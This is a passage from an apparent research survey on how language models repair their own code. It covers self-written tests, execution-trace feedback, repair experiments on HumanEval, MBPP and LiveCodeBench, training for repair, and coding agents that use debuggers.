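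A test suite is less likely to be correct when the model writes more tests. On HumanEval, the share of correct suites fell from 59% to 48% when the model wrote 20 tests per problem instead of 10.

### Repair after a failed test

Two kinds of feedback came from the test results. The first gave only the verdict that the program was wrong, and the second added the failed test's input, expected output and actual output (or the error message). A third kind, the trace without a verdict, gave the model only the variable values from the run. The table shows accuracy in per cent after two rounds. The last column comes from the study's January 2025 preprint, in which the researchers also repaired the programs with correct tests.

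| Model | Benchmark | Seed program | Own tests: bare verdict | Own tests: details | Trace, no verdict | Correct tests: details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | 87.8 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 | 92.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HumanEval+ | 89.0 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | HumanEval+ | 73.8 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | HumanEval+ | 81.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 | 84.1 |
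| GPT-4o | MBPP+ | 76.5 | 77.5 | 76.5 | 79.1 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MBPP+ | 77.0 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | MBPP+ | 71.2 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 69.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | MBPP+ | 70.6 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 74.3 |

Repair guided by self-written tests never did better than the seed programs on HumanEval+. On MBPP+, it gained a point only with GPT-4o, and only when the feedback was just a pass/fail verdict.

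With tests the model wrote itself, detailed feedback lowered accuracy in all eight rows compared with the bare verdict, but with correct tests it raised accuracy in all eight. The expected output is the most useful part of the feedback when it is right, but when it is wrong it leads the model to a specific mistake.

The correct tests were apparently also used to score the programs, because accuracy on the extended benchmarks never fell from one round to the next. The last column is therefore an upper limit, and it also shows how much a hidden check could inflate a score. Claude solved 155 HumanEval+ problems when the correct tests guided the repair and 130 when its own tests did. The bare pass/fail verdict is closer to what Reflexion was accused of, since a hidden check would reveal only whether the program was right. When that verdict came from the correct tests instead of self-written ones,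 GPT-4o solved six more HumanEval+ problems and Claude solved ten more.

### How a wrong test breaks a correct program

One HumanEval problem asks for `can_arrange`, which returns the largest index at which an element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. GPT-4o wrote a correct program that searches from the end of the list and stops at the first such element.

GPT-4o also wrote a test that expects `can_arrange([5, 4, 3, 2, 1])` to return 1. The program returned 4, which is correct. After being told that the program had failed, GPT-4o reinterpreted the task as finding the first index whose element is smaller than the one before it, and reversed the direction of the search.

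The new program is wrong, but it gives the right answers for both examples in the task description, `[1, 2, 4, 3, 5]` and `[1, 2, 3]`, because neither list has more than one drop. Checking the repair against those examples would not have caught the error.

The measured test accuracy predicts how often this situation arises. A correct program passes a suite only if every expected output in it is right. GPT-4o's seed programs were correct on 87.8% of HumanEval+ problems and 59.15% of its suites were correct. If the two were unrelated, the share of problems with a correct program and a wrong suite would be

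$$0.878 \times (1 - 0.5915) = 35.9\%$$

or 59 of the 164. The actual number of correct programs that failed their self-written tests was 55. It is probably a little lower because a misread task tends to spoil both the program and the tests.

Only 16 wrong programs failed their tests, so GPT-4o sent 71 programs to repair, of which 55 needed none. Another four wrong programs passed and escaped repair. If a round fixes a wrong program with probability $r$ and breaks a correct one with probability $b$, the expected change in the number of solved problems is

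$$16r - 55b$$

Repair reduces the number of solved problems whenever $b$ exceeds $0.29r$. With correct tests and detailed feedback, one round fixed four of GPT-4o's 20 wrong programs, so $r$ is about 0.2. At that rate, a round with self-written tests would fix about three of the 16 wrong programs. But the number of solved problems fell from 144 to 138 after one round, so GPT-4o must have broken about nine of the 55 correct programs, or one in six.

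### Competition problems

On harder problems, a failed self-written test is more often a sign of a real bug because more of the seed programs are wrong. The tests themselves are no better. On the easy LiveCodeBench problems, 90 of GPT-4o's correct programs and 14 of its wrong ones failed their self-written tests. The counts were 49 correct and 113 wrong on the medium problems, and 7 correct and 106 wrong on the hard ones. (A sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses the pattern for medium and hard problems.)

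The next table gives the total number of problems the four models solved after two rounds, calculated from the published percentages. For Qwen on the hard problems, it uses one solved problem out of 116 (0.9%), because the printed 8.6% is inconsistent with the model's overall score.

| Difficulty | Attempts | Seed program | Own tests: bare verdict | Own tests: details | Trace, no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
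| Easy | 636 | 524 | 505 | 482 | 529 |
| Medium | 700 | 201 | 217 | 201 | 209 |
| Hard | 464 | 30 | 31 | 24 | 32 |

Feedback that gave only the verdict produced 16 additional solutions on medium problems, but 12 of them came from GPT-4o. Across all difficulties, the four models together solved two fewer problems than their seed programs had. Only GPT-4o improved overall, from 46.0% to 49.1%.

Chen, Tao and colleagues don't expect even this gain to last. As models get better at contest problems, more of their seed programs will be correct, and wrong tests will do as much harm there as they do on easy problems.

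### Repair from variable values alone

Since the models got the inputs right more often than the expected outputs, Chen, Tao and colleagues tried using only the inputs. They ran the program on a self-written input and recorded the variables before and after each basic block, as LDB does. The model then judged each block against the task description. It repeated the code if it found the program correct and fixed the bug otherwise. Like LDB, the method shows only the first and last blocks of a long run.

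The model sees what the function returned, because the return value is one of the recorded variables, but not the expected output or whether the test passed. For `can_arrange`, the trace had three blocks and ended with a return value of 4. GPT-4o judged all three blocks correct and kept the program.

This avoided most of the damage. Across the three benchmarks and four models there were 3,968 attempts, and after two rounds the totals changed as follows:

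| Feedback | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own tests: bare verdict | −17 | −13 | −2 | −32 |
| Own tests: details | −41 | −40 | −48 | −129 |
| Trace, no verdict | 0 | +6 | +15 | +21 |

Chen, Tao and colleagues conclude that the trace consistently outperforms feedback from the test results. This holds for each model's average over the three benchmarks, but on LiveCodeBench GPT-4o solved more problems with the test results (221) than with the trace (214). The improvement over no repair is much smaller, at one additional problem solved in about 190 attempts. After the second round, Claude and Llama both scored slightly below their seed programs on average.

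Zhong and colleagues had left open whether a model could debug from runtime values without knowing if the result was right. These results suggest that it can mostly avoid breaking correct code but finds few bugs. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+ together, two rounds of repair with correct tests and their details raised the number of problems solved by 134 over the seed programs, while two rounds with the trace raised it by six. Repair with correct tests had the advantage of using the scoring tests, but even allowing for that, most of the benefit of repair came from knowing that the program was wrong and what the answer should have been.

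The experiment also doesn't show that the values were responsible for the small gain. The trace prompt asks whether the program is correct, while the other prompts first ask the model to fix the bug, then allow it to repeat its code. Some of the difference could come from that wording, since GPT-4 gained 3.2 points on MBPP in the Self-Debugging experiments by judging its own programs without running them. A control that asked the same question without a trace would separate the two effects.

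It is also unclear whether the verdict was completely removed. In a passage comparing all the methods, Chen, Tao and colleagues write that self-written tests trigger the debugging. If the model reviewed traces only for programs that failed those tests, the verdicts still determined which programs it could repair, even though it never saw the verdicts. A wrong program that passed the tests would then have had no chance of repair.

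## What repair adds to newer models and coding agents (2025–2026)

Most of the experiments so far used models from 2022 to 2024. Newer models write correct seed programs more often, which leaves less to repair, but they also make better use of error messages.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, allowing each an initial program and up to four rounds of repair per problem. The repair prompt contained only the task, the last program and the error message, with no reflection, explanation or trace. The table gives accuracy in per cent on HumanEval and on the cleaned MBPP set.

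| Model | HumanEval: seed program | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | MBPP: seed program | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 88.3 |
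| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 92.2 |

Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. A user would probably see smaller gains, because the loop ran each program on the same tests that scored it and so never stopped early on a program that would then fail. On MBPP, the models also wrote their first programs without seeing a test, from descriptions that are often vague. They may have learned what the task was from the first error message, which would help explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 63.8% to 86.8% in one round.

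Some repairs fixed the format of a reply rather than the logic of the program. Gemini 2.5 Pro started low on HumanEval partly because its reasoning text got mixed up with its code. Qwen3 had the same problem when its reasoning mode was on. Repair then raised its score by 14.0 points, from 75.0% to 89.0%, compared with 4.9 points, from 87.8% to 92.7%, when reasoning mode was off. Despite the larger gain, Qwen3 still finished lower with reasoning on.

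### Useful rounds and stubborn errors

The seven models together wrote 229 wrong seed programs on HumanEval and repaired 119 of them.

| Round | Programs still wrong | Repaired in this round | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

The first two rounds produced 83% of the repairs, so most of the ten rounds allowed in the LDB and MGDebugger experiments would be wasted on a loop like this one.

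Repair rates also varied by type of error. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of the programs that failed because of an undefined name and about 66% of those with syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but returns a wrong answer. The message for an undefined name identifies the missing variable, but a failed assertion doesn't show which part of the logic is wrong. Wrong answers were also the most common failure for all seven models.

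### Reasoning about the bug before fixing it

A second experiment compared three repair prompts over two rounds. The first gave only the error message. The second asked the model to explain the bug in one or two sentences before fixing it. The third asked for step-by-step reasoning about what the error meant, what caused it and how to fix it. The counts below follow from the published accuracies.

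| Model | Error message only | Short explanation first | Step-by-step reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 56 | 17 of 56 | 19 of 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 of 31 | 18 of 28 | 20 of 26 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6 of 20 | 10 of 19 | 12 of 17 |

Overall, the models repaired 31% of the wrong programs with the plain prompt, 44% with a short explanation and 52% with step-by-step reasoning. The larger models gained the most from the extra text. The short explanation is modelled on Self-Debugging, but it describes the failure rather than the code, so both longer prompts are closer to Reflexion's reflections without the memory.

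The starting counts differ because the online service returned different seed programs in each run, even at temperature zero, so small differences between prompts are unreliable.

### Scores near the ceiling

Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 96.3% on HumanEval, which leaves six problems unsolved, so a better repair method could gain at most 3.7 points. The improvement would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the method solved all six and still solved the other 158. All seven models failed several of the same HumanEval problems, so even a clearly better method is unlikely to solve all six.

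Variation between runs is about as large as the remaining room for improvement. With the same plain prompt, Llama 3.3 70B solved 149 problems after two rounds in the main experiment but 144 in the prompt comparison. That five-problem gap is larger than LDB's three-problem lead over Self-Debugging in the original HumanEval comparison with GPT-3.5.

Repair has more room to raise scores on harder problems. On 50 LiveCodeBench problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of four models after repair, at only 16%. It had started at zero, partly because contest problems require programs to read input and print output in a set format.

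### Repair against five fresh samples

On HumanEval, the study also compared four rounds of repair with five fresh samples at a higher temperature, scored by pass@5. The last column is the estimated cost of resampling if it also stopped at the first correct program.

| Model | Repair: accuracy | Repair: tokens | Resampling: accuracy | Resampling: tokens | Resampling with early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
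| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195K | 79.9% | 219K | 101K |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112K | 90.9% | 231K | 78K |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155K | 86.0% | 255K | 101K |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102K | 92.7% | 223K | 66K |

Repair uses fewer tokens than resampling in the published counts, but those counts appear to include all five samples for resampling even when the first one was correct, while repair stops as soon as a program passes. For Llama 3.3 70B, 231,000 tokens is about 280 for each of 820 samples. If the first sample failed on about 28 problems, as the seed program did, resampling with an early stop would need at most 164 + 28 × 4 = 276 samples, or 78,000 tokens. By this estimate, resampling with an early stop uses fewer tokens than repair for all four models.

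Repair still solved more problems with Llama 3.3 70B and Scout, but the error messages may not account for the whole advantage because the temperatures differed.

### Which feedback helps most

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave five models the same faulty programs with six kinds of feedback. The 572 tasks came from HumanEval; CoderEval, whose functions depend on other code in a project; and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. In the HumanEval and CoderEval tasks, the faults were planted errors or mistakes by a model, so the experiment measures how well models use feedback more than how well they repair their own code. The table gives the average percentage repaired in one attempt.

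| Feedback | All tasks | HumanEval | CoderEval | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds together | 63.6 | 90.7 | 43.7 | 56.4 |
| Critique by a model that saw the solution | 62.9 | 89.0 | 41.1 | 58.4 |
| Failed tests | 57.9 | 85.9 | 40.4 | 47.6 |
| "The code is wrong" | 53.1 | 79.6 | 36.1 | 43.5 |
| Warnings from a code checker | 49.2 | 81.4 | 31.2 | 34.9 |
| Critique by a model without the solution | 48.8 | 72.1 | 30.9 | 43.4 |

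Details of the failed tests raised the score by 4.8 points over telling the model only that its code was wrong. A critique from a model that knew the solution raised it by almost ten, but a real user would have no solution to show it. When the same model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote critiques without the solution, they lowered the score by 4.3 points. A stronger model might write better critiques, as Olausson and colleagues found when GPT-4 explained the mistakes of weaker models.

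The second and third rounds helped less than the first. On the SWE-bench tasks with test feedback, the average across the five models rose from 50.3% after one round to 55.2% after two and 56.8% after three.

### From prompting to training

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that is poor at repair stays poor at it. *LEDEX* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained small open models on repairs in four steps.

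1. The small models wrote 20 programs for each training problem, and an interpreter picked out those that failed a test.
2. GPT-3.5 explained each wrong program and proposed a repair.
3. The interpreter ran the repairs. The 13,735 that passed, together with their explanations, became training data.
4. After training on these examples, the models went through reinforcement learning. The reward for a repair depended on the tests it passed and its similarity to known correct repairs. The explanation earned a separate reward for resembling explanations that had led to a correct repair.

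The next table gives the repair success rate after one attempt in which the model explained the bug first, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model | Prompting only | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 15B | 6.4% | 16.6% | 17.6% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 8.1% | 17.6% | 20.8% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 12.0% | 20.1% | 23.5% |

Training on examples brought most of the gain. Asking for an explanation made repair slightly worse for two of the three models before training, but helped all three by less than a point after reinforcement learning.

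Training also improved the first attempts. CodeLlama 7B's accuracy on MBPP before repair rose from 38.2% to 48.9%, so better repair alone does not explain the higher accuracy after repair.

Jiang and colleagues also trained CodeLlama 7B on its own successful repairs. Its accuracy after repair on MBPP and HumanEval rose from 42.8% to 51.1%, compared with 57.2% when it was trained on repairs from GPT-3.5, a stronger model. Reinforcement learning on CodeLlama's own data added less than one point.

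Newer small models need less special training to repair code. Llama 3.1 8B repaired 10 of its 54 wrong HumanEval programs (19%) in the first round from a plain error message. That rate is close to the trained CodeLlama 7B's and more than twice the untrained version's, although the benchmarks differ. A likely reason is that developers now train general models in similar ways. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes large-scale training that combines rewards for working code with feedback from verifier models to develop self-correction.

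Later research concentrates on how to reward a repair that takes several steps:

- RLEF puts real error messages into the model's context and rewards the final program. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), this reduces the number of attempts a model needs.
- *MURPHY* (2025) extends GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, to several rounds of execution feedback.
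- *BoostAPR* (2026) assigns rewards to the changed lines as well as using test results, because a single score for a whole repair gives a noisy training signal.
- Maimon and colleagues, who train models to repair code from predicted outputs, supply real outputs at first, because a model might learn to ignore its own unreliable early predictions.

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) also apply training to reflection, though not yet for code. They compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, turned the differences into recovery rules, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to recover without seeing the rules. The five benchmarks test the use of external tools and services, not code generation or repair. Across them, the untrained model averaged 40.2, Reflexion on the same model 44.7 and the trained version 58.6. On one of the five, VitaBench, Reflexion lowered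 the score from 11.4 to 6.8.

### Coding agents and interactive debuggers

A coding agent is a language model that works on a whole repository through tools. It searches and edits files, runs tests and reads the results, and repeats this until it judges the task finished. The repair loop is part of its ordinary work, but the model decides what to run and when, and it changes selected lines instead of rewriting the whole program. Most agents debug through a shell, a command line where they can run programs and add print statements.

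An interactive debugger is the closest successor to LDB. The model chooses where to pause the program and which values to read, so it can inspect the middle of a long run, which LDB's fixed trace leaves out.

Early attempts to give agents a debugger had mixed results. *debug-gym* (2025) added pdb, Python's standard debugger, to agents that could already edit code and run tests. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) reports that pdb lowered repair rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini but raised them for reasoning models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One version of the agent got pdb only after its fifth rewrite, so that it could try quick repairs first.

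A debugger also requires the model to keep track of a session, and a wrong command can spoil it. InspectCoder (Wang et al.) manages the session with a layer of software between the model and pdb. The system repaired 67.9% of the BigCodeBench programs with the layer and 25.7% without it. Self-Debugging with explanation repaired 57.0% of the same programs, so using pdb directly was worse than using no debugger.

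Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, tested whether a debugger could replace the shell. They ran agents three times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, each of which requires fixing a reported bug so that certain failing tests pass, without breaking others. The agents could see the failing tests, which differs from the usual leaderboard rules. The debugger-only agent could still run tests and limited Python scripts, but had to use the debugger successfully before editing.

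| Tools | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Debugger instead of shell | 49.6% | 40.3% |
| Shell and debugger | 58.1% | 57.9% |

Replacing the shell with the debugger lowered scores by 7 points for one model and 16 for the other. Adding the debugger to the shell raised them by less than 1.5 points. GPT-OSS used about twice as many tokens per solved task with the debugger alone.

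A debugger could still be useful if it solved different tasks from the shell. To test this, Magnuson and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of two runs succeeds. If the shell agent solves a task in $c$ of three runs and the debugger agent in $d$ of three, the chance for one run of each is

$$1 - \frac{(3-c)(3-d)}{9}$$

For $c = 2$ and $d = 1$, this is 7/9, while any two of the three shell runs would include a success. Over all tasks, one run of each solved 60.3% with Nemotron and 60.0% with GPT-OSS, compared with 62.7% and 64.7% for two shell runs.

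These results cast doubt on comparisons from single runs. Wang and colleagues reported that InspectCoder repaired 33 programs that four other methods did not, but they ran each method only once. In a single-run pilot by Magnuson and colleagues, the debugger agent with Nemotron even beat the shell agent, 57.0% to 55.6%. They attribute much of the pilot's pattern to chance. But chance alone doesn't explain why GPT-OSS with the debugger fell from 52.2% in the pilot to 40.3% in the main experiment, where the standard deviation between runs was 0.8 points, so something in the setup probably changed too.

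The study provides little evidence about large bugs, where a debugger might help most, because only 22 of the 500 reference fixes touch three or more files. The two models may also have had more training with shells than with debuggers. Magnuson and colleagues cite SWE-PDB, a system in which training substantially improved both debugger use and repair.

### Finding bugs in short programs without running them

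Daxerer and colleagues tested the newest models in October 2026 on the kind of short program LDB was designed for. They planted 610 single-line faults in 144 LeetCode solutions and asked OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 and the open model Qwen 3.8 to identify the faulty line. They also rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables or restructuring loops, so that the models could rely less on remembered code. The table gives accuracy on the rewritten programs.

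| Model | No tools | Tools optional | Told to use the tools | Token use when told, compared with no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 27 times |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 15 times |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 18 times |

The models found nearly every fault by reading the code. When the tools were optional, they used the interactive debugger in at most 6.2% of attempts. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 usually ran the program on inputs they chose instead, and Luna 6 mostly used no tool. Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 still got most or all of the benefit.

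The task was easier than ordinary repair because the prompt said there was exactly one bug, and the models only had to find it. In an earlier experiment by Daxerer with 16 deliberately obscured LeetCode programs, optional tools for executing code raised the repair accuracy of the weaker model, Qwen 3.6, from 78.0% to 94.8%, but that of GPT-5.4 only from 91.3% to 91.7%.

Strong models need less help partly because they are better at predicting what code does without running it. Daxerer and colleagues cite results on CRUXEval, a test of predicting the outputs of short Python functions, where earlier models got 46% to 81% right and recent reasoning models get 93% to 98%. Tracing a short function without running it is now much less likely to mislead a strong model than it was when Zhong and colleagues proposed using real runtime values instead.

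### Reflection, explanation and traces in current systems

Explanation now mainly takes the form of reasoning about the error before fixing it. Reasoning models do this without a special prompt. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in FeedbackEval, had the highest average repair rate, 63.4%. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason step by step raised its rate by about three points on a sample of 100 CoderEval programs, a smaller gain than in the HumanEval prompt comparison.

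The notes that agents carry from one context to the next are similar to Reflexion's memory. In experiments by Magnuson and colleagues, a progress summary replaced the conversation after every 50 turns, while the edited files remained. The summary covered the whole task, not just the last failure, but none of the experiments measured how much it contributed.

Agents also still use real variable values, but usually get them by printing them or running a small script. Neither of the 2026 debugger experiments uses LDB's fixed trace with a verdict on every block.

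The failed test is still the most important part of the feedback. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a placebo-controlled study of small code models that separates the value of a failing test from that of a second look at the problem. It attributes the benefit of feedback to the test, which gives the model a concrete case that its program gets wrong. The survey also describes FLARE, which has the same aim as LDB's block verdicts and uses a small diagnostic model to mark suspicious lines before the main model revises the program.
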